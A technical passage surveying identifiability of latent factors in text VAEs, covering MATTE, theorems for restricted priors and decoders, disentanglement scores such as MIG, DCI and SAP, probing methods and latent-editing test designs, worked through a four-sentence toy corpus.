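MATTE, Yan and colleagues' style-transfer model, replaces absolute sparsity with a comparison between two groups of latent variables, content $c$ and style $s$. Each may affect many parts of the sentence, which the theory represents as a sequence of word embeddings (vectors that stand for words). Two theorems cover the two groups:

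- **Content.** Suppose that every style variable affects fewer embedding coordinates than every content variable. Among the models that match the distribution of the text, one whose style variables have the fewest links to the output recovers the content block, free of style.
- **Style.** Suppose also that no content variable and style variable have footprints where one contains the other. Minimising the overlap between the two groups then recovers the style block as well.

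Both theorems assume a smooth, invertible decoder whose effects vary enough across the latent space. Yan and colleagues argue that language meets the first condition because style tends to be local. Tense, for example, mostly shows up in verbs.

The four-sentence corpus shows why the second condition matters. Suppose number is content, tense is style, and we count affected words instead of embedding coordinates. Number affects the noun and the verb, while tense affects only the verb, so the first condition holds. But every word that tense affects is also affected by number. Replacing tense with match would leave the sets of affected words unchanged, because match also affects only the verb once number is fixed. The content theorem would identify number, but we could not use sparsity to distinguish tense from match. Embeddings could make this possible if some of their coordinates responded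 only to tense and others only to number.

Both theorems identify blocks of latent dimensions, so they would support the claim that a single dimension encodes tense only if the style block had one dimension and tense were the only style factor.

MATTE implements these ideas in a VAE whose code is split into content and style. Two invertible networks, conditioned on the domain, convert the blocks into independent variables $\tilde c$ and $\tilde s$, and the second network also takes content as input. The training objective penalizes style's effect on the decoder's output and its overlap with content. A learned mask limits the size of the content block. To change a sentence's sentiment, Yan and colleagues replace $\tilde s$ with its average over sentences that have the desired sentiment, convert it back to a style code, and decode it with the original content. Training uses no sentiment labels,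 but computing this average does. To turn negative sentences positive, they used 100 labelled positive sentences.

They trained the model on film, restaurant and product reviews and a smaller set of news text. The table gives results for restaurant reviews from Yelp. Accuracy is the percentage of outputs that a sentiment classifier assigned to the target class. BLEU measures word overlap with the original from 0 to 100, and the G-score combines the two.

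| Model | Accuracy | BLEU | G-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 40.3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| CPVAE | 14.5 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
| Optimus | 13.6 | 69.8 | 21.2 |
| MATTE | 34.3 | 50.1 | 26.3 |
| B-GST (trained with style labels) | 82.0 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

MATTE had the highest G-score of the models trained without labels in all four domains. It builds on CPVAE, an earlier text VAE with a separate style variable, and more than doubled CPVAE's accuracy on Yelp with almost the same BLEU. Still, about two thirds of its outputs did not have the target sentiment. Some also changed the content. For example, "I still love it" became "I never played it". Human judges ranked MATTE's output best more often than Optimus's, but they rated Optimus higher for fluency and preserving content.

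The effects of the individual penalties fit the theorems. The penalty on style's influence helped the model preserve content. It raised BLEU on Yelp from 49.0, for a version that only let style depend on content, to 56.3, but cut accuracy from 22.1% to 13.2%. Adding the overlap penalty helped the model isolate style, raising accuracy to 33.7%, but lowered BLEU to 49.1.

Yan and colleagues also plotted MATTE's style codes for 1,000 Yelp sentences and found that past and present tense separated more cleanly than in CPVAE. MATTE's style block therefore contains information about tense. But they changed sentiment by editing the same block, so the plot is not evidence that tense has its own dimension.

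### Restricted priors and decoders

The impossibility theorem applies to decoders that can compensate for any change of the latent space. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) consider piecewise affine decoders, which divide the latent space into regions and apply a linear map plus a constant in each. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, have this form. The prior is a mixture of any number of Gaussian clusters. Its dimensions can be dependent, and the cluster each observation came from can be unknown.

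They prove identifiability results under increasingly strong assumptions. The weaker assumptions identify the prior, or the prior and the decoder together, up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Stronger assumptions about the clusters leave only permutation, scaling and shifts undetermined. The standard normal prior has only one cluster, so it doesn't rule out rotations. Affine identifiability would still guarantee that linear classifiers can recover the same properties from any two well-fitting codes.

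Clusters can also serve the same purpose as genres. Once only affine maps remain, two clusters with covariances $I$ and $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$ are enough to exclude the 45-degree rotation, provided the dimensions are independent within each cluster. No third cluster is needed to exclude curved maps, because those are already ruled out.

*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) reverses the roles of prior and decoder. The decoder is real analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. This is true of functions such as tanh and GELU, but not of ReLU. The latent variables are independent and identically distributed, and their prior has a kink, like the Laplace density $\tfrac1{2b}e^{-|z|/b}$ at zero.

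The proof compares two equally good codes. An analytic map $h$ must connect them, and the change-of-variables formula requires

$$\sum_i\log\rho(z_i)-\sum_i\log\rho\big(h_i(z)\big)=\log\lvert\det J_h(z)\rvert,$$

where $\rho$ is the prior density of one variable and $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$. The right-hand side is smooth, so the kinks on the left must cancel. With two Laplace variables, the kinks of the first sum lie on the axes, where $z_1=0$ or $z_2=0$. After a 45-degree rotation, those of the second sum lie on the diagonals and cannot cancel them. Further steps show that $h$ can only reorder the variables, flip their signs and shift them. The impossibility theorem's construction does not get around this, because it passes through the Laplace distribution's cumulative distribution function, which is not analytic at zero.

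In simulations with 15 variables and two kinds of mixing, a Laplace prior gave average correlations of 0.97 and 0.93 between true and recovered variables. A Gaussian prior gave about 0.5 in both cases. Networks with tanh activations also did far better than those with leaky ReLU. But a Laplace distribution cut off at $\pm2$, which the theorem covers, gave only 0.48 and 0.47. Manring and Huang say this is because analytic networks can approximate almost any function on a bounded region, including those the theorem excludes.

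They raise the same objection to piecewise affine decoders. Such a network can approximate almost any process, but the guarantee holds only if the true process belongs to the assumed class. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that the assumptions are true. Text VAEs also don't usually meet the assumptions of either result. LSTMs and transformers are not piecewise affine, because they use functions such as tanh and softmax. GPT-2's activations are analytic, but text VAEs usually have a normal prior, for which the analytic theorem fails. Switching to a Laplace prior is easy, but nothing known about tense or number implies that the density of their latent values has a kink at zero.

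### Discrete text hides the code

These theorems all assume that the data determine the latent code, apart from noise whose effect can be removed mathematically. In the four-sentence corpus, all codes in a quadrant produce the same sentence, so no method can recover $z$ from the sentence.

The two-genre example therefore fails. Giving $z_1$ a variance of 4 changes how far the codes lie from the boundary between past and present, but not how often they fall on each side. Every sentence still has probability 1/4 in both genres, so a model with rotated axes and the same standard normal prior in both genres fits perfectly. The covariance of $-1.5$ would exclude the rotation if we could observe the codes, but we observe only sentences. Changing a mean alters the frequencies but, as with the simulated coin, we can recover only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation from them.

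The published version of the iVAE paper claimed that its result extended to discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, though they say their experiments strongly suggest identification is possible.

*Binary Independent Component Analysis* (Hyttinen, Barin-Pacela and Hyvärinen, 2021) analyses a simpler case. A matrix linearly mixes Gaussian sources whose means and variances differ between segments of the data, and a noisy threshold turns each result into 0 or 1. As in the four-sentence corpus, the probability of an observation is the mass that a Gaussian places in one quadrant. Stretching the axes does not change that mass, so the scale in each segment cannot be estimated from the data.

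With only two observed variables, this loss makes the model unidentifiable, however many segments there are. For example, if tense depends on one source and number on both, a model in which number depends on one source and tense on both fits every genre equally well. In simulations with more observed variables, Hyttinen and colleagues found that the sources seemed identifiable. They have not proved this, and their mixing is linear, unlike a neural decoder's.

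Longer texts could help for the same reason. Suppose half of all codes give the past tense a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. With one verb per text, the data look the same as data from a decoder that always uses 0.5. With two verbs drawn independently from the same code, the tenses agree in $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of texts, compared with 50% for the decoder that always uses 0.5. Yi and colleagues state the general requirement that, when a random step turns hidden quantities into data, different distributions of those quantities must lead to different distributions of data. One verb per text does not meet this requirement, and a second verb supplies some of the missing information.

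An autoregressive decoder removes this advantage because it can match the second verb's tense to the first without using the latent code. Identifiability for text therefore also requires limits on what information the decoder can get from earlier words.

### Ambiguity, dependence and imperfect training

Some sentences do not determine their factors, and representing words continuously would not change this. The subject of "The sheep slept" can be singular or plural, so no function of the sentence can recover the subject's number. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming an injective decoder, which never maps two different codes to the same output.

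Dependence between properties can lead iVAE to the wrong factors. Suppose "The dog barks" and "The dogs barked" each make up 40% of one genre and 30% of another, while "The dog barked" and "The dogs bark" each make up 10% of the first genre and 20% of the second. Tense and number are then correlated in both genres. Now define a different property, match, as whether a sentence is one of the first two. Number and match are independent within each genre, and only the frequency of match differs between genres. With genre as the side variable, iVAE would therefore favor number and match over tense and number. The sparse VAE and MATTE allow dependence between properties, but rely on sparsity assumptions instead of independence.

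Recovering the factors through training requires further assumptions. Willetts and Paige note that the guarantee for iVAE requires unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model, an encoder that can represent the exact posterior, and the global maximum of the objective. On the four-sentence corpus, the usual Gaussian encoder cannot represent the exact posterior, even with unlimited data. Moran and colleagues prove that the factors of a sparse VAE are identifiable, but they do not prove that their algorithm finds them, because its objective can have many local optima.

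### What labels and sentence pairs add

Tense labels supply information that the sentences lack. If training penalises wrong predictions of tense from dimension 1, a model rotated by 45 degrees has a higher loss than one with the original axes, because it gets 25% of the tenses wrong. Labels also determine which property the dimension encodes. But they do not keep tense out of other dimensions, or other properties out of dimension 1, unless the objective includes a term for that purpose.

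Pairs of sentences that differ in one property can distinguish the matched code from the rotated one. In the matched code, "The dog barks" is $(-1,-1)$ and "The dog barked" is $(1,-1)$, so only one dimension changes. After the 45-degree rotation, they become $(-1.41,0)$ and $(0,-1.41)$, so both dimensions change. A training objective that allows only one dimension to differ within such a pair would exclude the rotated code.

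Pairs that differ only in tense cannot exclude a code for number and match. Changing the tense changes match but not number, so only one dimension of that code differs. "The dog barks" and "The dogs bark" reveal such a code because number and match both change while tense stays the same. To establish a dimension for tense, we therefore also need pairs in which tense does not change. Yan and colleagues point out that collecting pairs or labels takes a lot of work and is sometimes infeasible, so they looked for assumptions that could replace them.

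## Evidence from probes and disentanglement scores

Labels that weren't used in training can still be used to test a trained model. A researcher encodes labelled sentences and measures how each dimension of the code relates to tense, number and other properties. A probe is a classifier trained to predict one property from all or part of the code. A disentanglement score summarizes in a single number how all the dimensions relate to all the labelled properties. Most of these scores come from work on synthetic images, where the labels are the true factors, but the labelled properties of natural text may not be the factors that generated it.

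### Scores that hold one factor fixed

The BetaVAE score appeared in 2017 together with the β-VAE. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a factor, such as tense, and generate pairs of sentences that share its value while everything else varies at random.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two mean codes in each dimension, and average these differences over the pairs.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell from the averaged differences which factor was fixed. Its accuracy is the score.

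If dimension 1 encodes only tense, its average difference is zero whenever tense is fixed, and the classifier can learn this pattern.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found that the score can reach 100% even when the code omits one factor. In their example, a β-VAE trained on simple shapes used three dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation. The doubled code for the four-sentence corpus, which stores tense twice and drops number, shows why. Both dimensions stay constant when tense is fixed and vary when number is fixed, so the classifier is always right even though the code contains nothing about number.

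Kim and Mnih's replacement, the FactorVAE score, also fixes one factor at a time. It divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole data set, then records which dimension varies least. A majority vote assigns each dimension to a factor, and the score is the accuracy of that assignment. The doubled code scores only 50%, because its two dimensions always vary equally.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) argue in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that the FactorVAE score detects whether factors line up with single dimensions, and that the BetaVAE score does not. On the four-sentence corpus with mean codes, however, both scores stay at 100% until the rotation reaches 45 degrees, where they fall to 50%. This happens because fixing tense leaves dimension 1 varying less than dimension 2 at every rotation below 45 degrees.

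Both scores also require sentences in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary freely. Researchers can generate such sentences with a synthetic grammar but cannot get them from a corpus of reviews, so those who work with natural text more often use scores that need only labelled examples.

### The mutual information gap and modularity

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it compares the two dimensions that carry the most information about it. If $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the factors, $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy, and $j^{(k)}$ is the most informative dimension for factor $k$, then

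$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j^{(k)}}I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second-best dimension's value lowers the score for rotated codes, where several dimensions share a factor, and for redundant codes, where a second dimension repeats the first.

For the four-sentence corpus, suppose first that the codes are draws from the exact posterior. Dimension 1 then carries one bit about tense and none about number, dimension 2 does the reverse, and the MIG is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the probability of the past tense given $u_1$ is $\Phi(u_1)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal's cumulative distribution function. Since $u_1$ is itself standard normal, $\Phi(u_1)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the information is

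$$I(u_1;\text{tense})=1-\int_0^1 h(p)\,dp=1-\frac{1}{2\ln2}\approx0.28\text{ bits},$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy in bits of a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. By symmetry, each rotated dimension carries 0.28 bits about tense and 0.28 about number. The two best dimensions for each property are tied, so the MIG is 0.

With mean codes, each rotated dimension carries half a bit of information about each property, and the MIG again falls from 1 to 0. If codes are instead sampled from the Gaussian encoder, with means of ±0.8 and standard deviations of 0.6, noise reduces dimension 1's information about tense to 0.68 bits before the rotation. The MIG therefore falls from 0.68 to 0.

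The choice between mean and sampled codes matters more at other angles. After an 18-degree rotation, samples from the exact posterior give 0.68 bits about tense in one dimension and 0.05 in the other, so the MIG is 0.63. In each dimension, the mean codes take a different value for each of the four sentences. Either dimension therefore identifies the sentence and both its properties, so the MIG is 0.

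Chen and colleagues defined the MIG on sampled codes. Locatello and colleagues used mean codes, for consistency with other scores, and sorted each dimension's values into 20 bins. Without bins, each dimension would carry complete information about every property, because nearly every sentence in a real corpus has its own mean code. How much mixing the score can detect therefore depends on the width of the bins. A 1-degree rotation of the four mean codes leaves each pair of neighbouring values in the same bin, so the MIG stays at 1.

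A MIG of 1 does not mean that each dimension encodes only one property. Felhi points out that a code with every factor in a single dimension, such as the single-line code, also scores 1. Felhi describes a complementary score, MIG-sup, which compares the two *factors* that each dimension carries the most information about. The single-line code has a MIG-sup of 0. But MIG-sup averages over all dimensions, so unused ones lower it. Adding 30 unused dimensions to the matched code would reduce its MIG-sup from 1 to 0.06.

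Ridgeway and Mozer measure modularity directly. Let $m_{if}$ be the mutual information between dimension $i$ and factor $f$, and let $\theta_i$ be the largest of these values for dimension $i$. With $N$ factors, the dimension's score is

$$1-\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i=\frac{\sum_{f\neq f^*}m_{if}^2}{\theta_i^2(N-1)},$$

where $f^*$ is the factor with the largest value. The overall score is the average over dimensions. It gives the doubled code full marks, so Ridgeway and Mozer pair it with an explicitness score, which measures how well logistic regression recovers each factor value from the whole code.

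The modularity formula can give a high score to a dimension that encodes more than one property. It squares the dimension's information about each secondary property, relative to the main one, so small amounts barely lower the score, and the 18-degree rotation still scores 0.996. It also divides the penalty by $N-1$, the number of secondary properties, which reduces the effect of larger amounts. In a corpus with nine labelled properties, a dimension that carries equal information about two of them and none about the other seven scores $1-\tfrac18=0.875$.

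### DCI and SAP

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) bases its scores on predictors instead of mutual information. Eastwood and Williams train one regressor per factor on the whole code and extract $R_{ij}$, the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$. For a linear regressor, $R_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight on dimension $i$. Their three scores, abbreviated DCI, are disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness.

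With $K$ factors and $D$ dimensions, the first two are

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},$$

$$C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{D}\tilde P_{ij}\log_D\tilde P_{ij},\qquad \tilde P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}.$$

$D_i$ is 1 if dimension $i$ matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. $C_j$ is 1 if factor $j$ depends on only one dimension. The overall disentanglement score weights each $D_i$ by the dimension's share of the total importance, so dead dimensions have little effect. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error.

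In the matched code, linear regression predicts tense from dimension 1 alone and number from dimension 2 alone, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. After the 45-degree rotation, all four weights have the same absolute size, so every $P_{ij}$ and $\tilde P_{ij}$ is 1/2 and both scores are 0. Informativeness does not change, because the regressors can undo the rotation. Eastwood and Williams note that when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, informativeness remains valid, but disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

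*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score. It is computed by predicting each factor from one dimension at a time, then averaging the gap between the two best dimensions across factors. For a categorical property such as tense, the prediction applies cut-offs to the dimension's value and is scored by balanced accuracy, which weights categories equally. With two categories, chance is 50%, so even the matched code, where one dimension predicts the property perfectly and the others are at chance, scores only $1-0.5=0.5$.

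Kumar and colleagues assign a dimension that never varies a predictability of 0 instead of chance level, which gives the single-line code an oddly high SAP score. Its first dimension predicts each property with 75% accuracy from one cut-off and its second never varies, so its score is 0.75, higher than the matched code's.

The table compares the scores on the same corpus, using draws from the exact posterior throughout and linear-regression weights for DCI.

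| Measure | No rotation | 18° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores | 100% | over 99% | 50% |
| Modularity | 1 | 0.996 | 0 |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement and completeness | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| SAP | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier on the whole code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 18 degrees, dimension 1 still predicts tense 90% of the time. The code looks almost perfect on some scores and badly entangled on others, so a number such as 0.6 means little unless the reader knows which score it is and how it was computed.

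### Six scores on two ideal codes

Zhang and colleagues compared six scores on the two ideal codes for their four-letter toy language. They computed the scores directly on the codes, without training a model, and multiplied them by 100. The second column lists the criteria that each score reflects, according to their classification.

| Score | Criteria | One dimension per letter | Two dimensions per letter |
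|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | modularity | 100 | 100 |
| Modularity | modularity | 100 | 100 |
| FactorVAE | modularity, compactness | 100 | 100 |
| MIG | compactness | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| DCI | all three | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| SAP | compactness, explicitness | 4.68 | 3.98 |

The MIG drops sharply because the second dimension for each letter is nearly as informative as the first. A compactness score is meant to behave this way, and Sepliarskaia and colleagues also class the MIG and SAP as measures of compactness. The FactorVAE score does not react to the second dimension, which casts doubt on classifying it as a measure of compactness. Locatello and colleagues group it with modularity measures.

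The low scores in the first column are estimation errors, because that code meets all three criteria. Binning could explain the MIG of 81. If the 20 values of a letter lie at random positions along a dimension and the estimator uses 20 equal bins, some values share a bin, and on average about 18% of the information is lost. The low SAP score is probably due to the linear classifier, which cannot easily separate a value in the middle of a dimension from the values on both sides. A perfect code for a property with many values, such as the choice of noun, can therefore have a SAP score of only 5.

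Trained image models show similar discrepancies. Kumar and colleagues compared one of their own models of simple shapes with a β-VAE. Their model had a higher BetaVAE score (98.7 against 95.7) but a lower SAP score (0.19 against 0.55). They judged the β-VAE better disentangled after looking at the images produced by changing one dimension at a time. Locatello and colleagues show two models whose images look about equally disentangled. The first has a higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94).

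To find out why disentanglement scores disagree, Locatello and colleagues split each score into a matrix that relates dimensions to factors and a rule that reduces the matrix to a number. Changing the matrix while keeping the rule often changed the ranking of models. They recommend applying the DCI rule to a matrix of importances from boosted decision trees or a matrix of mutual information, and ideally to both.

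The choice of predictor also affects DCI. Eastwood and Williams tested a β-VAE and an InfoGAN on images of a teapot. With linear regressors, the β-VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.66 and the InfoGAN had 0.75. With random forests, which can capture nonlinear relations, the scores were 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. The β-VAE scored lower with linear regressors partly because it stored information nonlinearly.

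Locatello and colleagues found the scores fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100. One reason is that small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. When an unrelated dimension is split into 20 bins and the property has two values, the dimension appears to carry about $19/(2n\ln2)$ bits about the property, where $n$ is the number of sentences. This is 0.14 bits for 100 sentences and 0.001 for 10,000.

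### Probing the whole code or one dimension

Many studies of sentence representations train a probe on the whole vector. High accuracy shows that the probe can recover the property from the vector, but it doesn't show whether any one dimension encodes that property. For example, a linear probe predicts tense perfectly from both the matched code and the rotated one.

A probe trained on dimension 1 alone distinguishes the matched code from the rotated one, predicting tense with 100% accuracy for the matched code and 75% for the rotated one. Even 100% accuracy doesn't rule out that another dimension also carries tense. A second probe, trained on every dimension *except* the first, can test this. It performs at chance on the matched code and is always right on the doubled code. Probing dimension 1 for number then tests whether the dimension carries anything besides tense.

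Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, developed a method for finding the smallest useful set of dimensions. Training a separate probe for every possible set would be impractical, so they fit one multivariate Gaussian to the vectors for each value of a property. Deleting dimensions from the mean and covariance gives the distribution over the remaining ones. A greedy search then adds the dimension that most improves the prediction at each step.

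"Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection" adds dimensions to a probe one at a time and measures how much information each adds about a grammatical property. In fastText and BERT word representations from 36 languages, most properties could be read from a few dimensions, and fastText concentrated them more than BERT did. In the four-sentence corpus, the information gained at each step would distinguish the two codes. In the matched code, the first dimension gives one bit about tense and the second adds nothing. In the rotated code, the first gives 0.28 bits and the second adds the remaining 0.72.

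However, the Gaussian assumption can cause a probe to miss a property. In the code for number and match, the two tenses have the same mean in each dimension, so neither dimension alone helps predict tense. A greedy search that stops when the first step brings no gain would miss that the two dimensions together determine tense.

### Separating the code from the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, so high accuracy may partly reflect what the probe memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task that has arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and use that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control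 task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that popular probes of ELMo, an early model of words in context, were not selective, meaning they also did well at predicting labels assigned to words at random. Probes on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but those on the second layer were much more selective. Accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to which layer represents parts of speech better.

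One could test a probe on a sentence code by giving every verb in the vocabulary a random label and checking whether the probe learns these labels as easily as tense. In the four-sentence corpus, match can serve as the arbitrary labelling. A linear probe on the matched code gets tense right for all four sentences and match right for at most three, so its selectivity is 25 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer can fit both perfectly, so its selectivity is zero.

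Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against preferring simple probes when estimating how much information a representation contains, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. But a representation can't contain more information about tense than the sentence does, and any representation that preserves the whole sentence contains all of it. The total amount of information in the whole representation is then uninteresting, and it is more useful to measure how easily that information can be extracted.

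Showing that only one dimension encodes tense requires both a simple probe and a powerful one. A simple probe can show that dimension 1 separates past from present with a single cut-off. Showing that the other dimensions contain no information about tense requires the strongest probe available, because a linear probe might miss information arranged as in the single-line code.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's accuracy and the ease of achieving it in one measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the codes. One version sends the labels in blocks. The first block of $t_1$ labels, each with $K$ possible values, takes $t_1\log_2K$ bits. Before each later block, the probe trains on all the labels sent so far. Each new label then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability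 the probe assigns to that label.

Suppose a probe is trained on each of two codes to predict whether 1,000 labelled sentences are in the past or present tense. With both codes, the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, and the probe eventually needs only 0.3 bits per label. With the first code, it reaches that rate after 100 examples, so the total is $100+900\times0.3=370$ bits. With the second, it needs 0.8 bits per label for the next 400 examples before reaching that rate, so the total is $100+320+150=570$ bits. The probe's final accuracy may be the same with both codes, but tense is easier to learn from the first. Sending the labels without either code would take 1,000 bits.

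Later work extended both approaches. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu et al., 2022) adds to the DCI scores a measure of how much capacity a predictor needs to use the code, so that a result no longer depends on one choice of regressor. *Conditional Probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) measures how much better a probe performs when it receives a representation together with a baseline than when it receives the baseline alone. If the baseline is sentence length, for example, a dimension gets credit only for what it adds to length in predicting tense.

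### Confounds, correlated labels and chance

Length is a serious confound for sentence VAEs. Bowman and colleagues found that the codes of these models stored the number of words. "The dog will bark" is one word longer than "The dog barks", so a dimension that records only length can predict the future tense. Comparing sentences of equal length removes this confound, though others may remain. In reviews, for instance, the past tense may be more common in complaints about a particular visit, which would let a sentiment dimension predict tense.

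Correlated labels affect the scores as well as the probes. In the uneven version of the corpus, the number dimension also carries 0.28 bits about tense, which lowers the MIG of the *matched* code from 1 to 0.72. DCI still gives this code the maximum score, because its regressors take both dimensions as input and number adds nothing to the prediction of tense once the tense dimension is included. Kumar and colleagues warn of a related ambiguity in SAP, where one dimension may predict two factors well only because the factors are correlated.

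A balanced test set can distinguish a dimension that encodes number from one that encodes tense. If the four sentences are equally frequent, the number dimension's accuracy for tense falls from 80% to 50%, while a true tense dimension stays at 100%. Balancing natural text requires discarding or reweighting sentences, and it works only for labelled properties.

Searching many dimensions can also turn up a correlation by chance. Suppose none of the 768 dimensions of a code has any relation to tense, and a researcher correlates each with the tense of 200 sentences. The chance correlations have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{200}=0.07$. If the dimensions are independent, the largest of the 768 correlations is typically about 0.24 in absolute value, enough for a cut-off on that dimension to classify roughly 60% of those sentences correctly. With 32 dimensions, the largest would be about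 0.16. Trying several properties or seeds and reporting the best result makes a coincidence more likely.

Choosing the dimension on one set of sentences and testing it on another removes this bias. A researcher with too few sentences to split can shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and compare the highest correlation from the real labels with the highest from each shuffle. Significance at the 5% level, corrected for 768 tests, requires a correlation of about 0.28, which is still weak because it accounts for only 8% of the variance.

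### What a high score supports

Most scores average over properties or dimensions, which can hide the result for the one of interest. A code for number and match has a MIG of 0.5 when the labels are tense and number, because the gap is 1 for number and 0 for tense. The same code scores 1 when the labels are number and match. A claim that dimension 3 encodes tense therefore needs the underlying matrix, which shows how much information dimension 3 carries about each labelled property and how much every other dimension carries about tense.

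Suppose that dimension 3 predicts tense on new, balanced sentences and carries no information about the other labels, and that a strong probe cannot predict tense from the other dimensions. This is good evidence that the encoder separates tense from the other labelled properties, but not that tense was a factor in the process that produced the text, or that training with another seed would give the same result. Dimension 3 could also encode an unlabelled property, such as formality, without lowering its scores.

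Another difficulty, according to Felhi, is that many factors in text are hard to define as variables with known distributions. Tense and number each have a short list of values, but sentence meaning does not. Evaluating how well a code separates meaning from syntax also requires a measure of semantic similarity, which is itself an unsolved problem.

All the scores and probes described here use only the encoder's output, so a high score is not evidence that changing the dimension would change the tense of the decoded sentence.

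## Evidence from changing a latent value and decoding

To find out whether the decoder uses a dimension to express tense, a researcher has to change that dimension's value, decode the new latent vector, and see which properties of the sentence changed.

### Four kinds of edit

A traversal moves one dimension through a range of values while the others stay fixed. Mercatali and Freitas used ranges such as −2 to 2 and counted a property as disentangled only if the decoded sentences changed in that property alone. Their β-VAE failed this test for tense. From "you will not attend the party", it produced only one new sentence, "you will not sign the paper", which has a different verb and object but the same tense. JointVAE, which combines discrete and continuous latent variables, changed the tense, but it also changed the verb and object in one output, "you did not join the wedding".

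A swap exchanges the values of one dimension between two sentences. In the four-sentence corpus, suppose the mean codes are ±0.8 in each dimension. "The dog barks" is then $(-0.8,-0.8)$ and "The dogs barked" is $(0.8,0.8)$. Swapping dimension 1 gives $(0.8,-0.8)$ and $(-0.8,0.8)$, which decode to "The dog barked" and "The dogs bark", so the sentences exchange tense but keep their grammatical number. After the 45-degree rotation, the two original codes become $(-1.13,0)$ and $(1.13,0)$. Swapping dimension 1 now turns each sentence into the other, which exchanges both tense and number.

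To test interpolation, Zhang decodes nine evenly spaced points between two codes. The smoothness score is the distance in meaning between the two end sentences divided by the sum of the distances between consecutive sentences, so a path that passes through unrelated meanings scores low.

Latent arithmetic adds and subtracts whole codes. *mu-Forcing* (2019) takes two sentences with similar content and opposite sentiment, and treats the difference between their codes as a sentiment vector that can be added to other codes. In Zhang's example of plain addition, the sum of the codes for "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" may decode to "animals produce milk". The output is still about animals, and the share of outputs that keep such a shared feature is used as a score.

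Interpolation and arithmetic cannot establish that a single dimension encodes tense, because they give the same sentences after any rotation of the axes. For example, the code of "The dog barked" minus that of "The dog barks" plus that of "The dogs bark" is $(0.8,0.8)$ with the original axes and $(1.13,0)$ with the rotated ones, and both decode to "The dogs barked". This is evidence that the code has a *direction* for tense, which may span several dimensions. Traversals and swaps depend on the axes, so a claim about one dimension needs evidence from one of these.

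### A sound design

A test of whether dimension 3 controls tense could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the dimension using one set of sentences, and draw a large random sample from another set for the test.
2. Encode each sentence in the sample and decode its code unchanged.
3. Replace the value of dimension 3 with the value from another randomly chosen sentence, keep all other dimensions fixed, and decode again.
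4. Have a parser or human annotators label both decoded sentences for tense and for every other property of interest.
5. Report the flip rate of each property, which is the share of pairs in which the two sentences differ in that property.
6. Repeat the procedure with a randomly chosen dimension as a control.

Step 4 compares two decoded sentences because VAEs reconstruct imperfectly. Comparing an edited output with the original sentence would make reconstruction errors look like effects of the edit.

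Replacement values come from real sentences because a decoder may never have learned to handle other values. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues interpolated between the codes of two test sentences in their toy language rather than between draws from the prior, which might have landed where the model was poorly fitted.

The control dimension gives a baseline for side effects and labelling errors. For example, if the parser mislabels the tense of 5% of odd-sounding sentences, tense will occasionally appear to flip no matter which dimension is changed.

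Felhi used a design close to this one to study syntactic roles. He resampled one group of dimensions at a time from the prior, decoded with and without the change, and used a parser to record how often the wording of each role changed. In *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice*, Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020) also ran a program on the decoded sentences to extract who did what to whom. An earlier version of Felhi's procedure counted the object as unchanged when neither sentence in a pair had a direct object. This lowers the flip rate for objects, so he later excluded such pairs. The same problem can arise with any property that some sentences lack.

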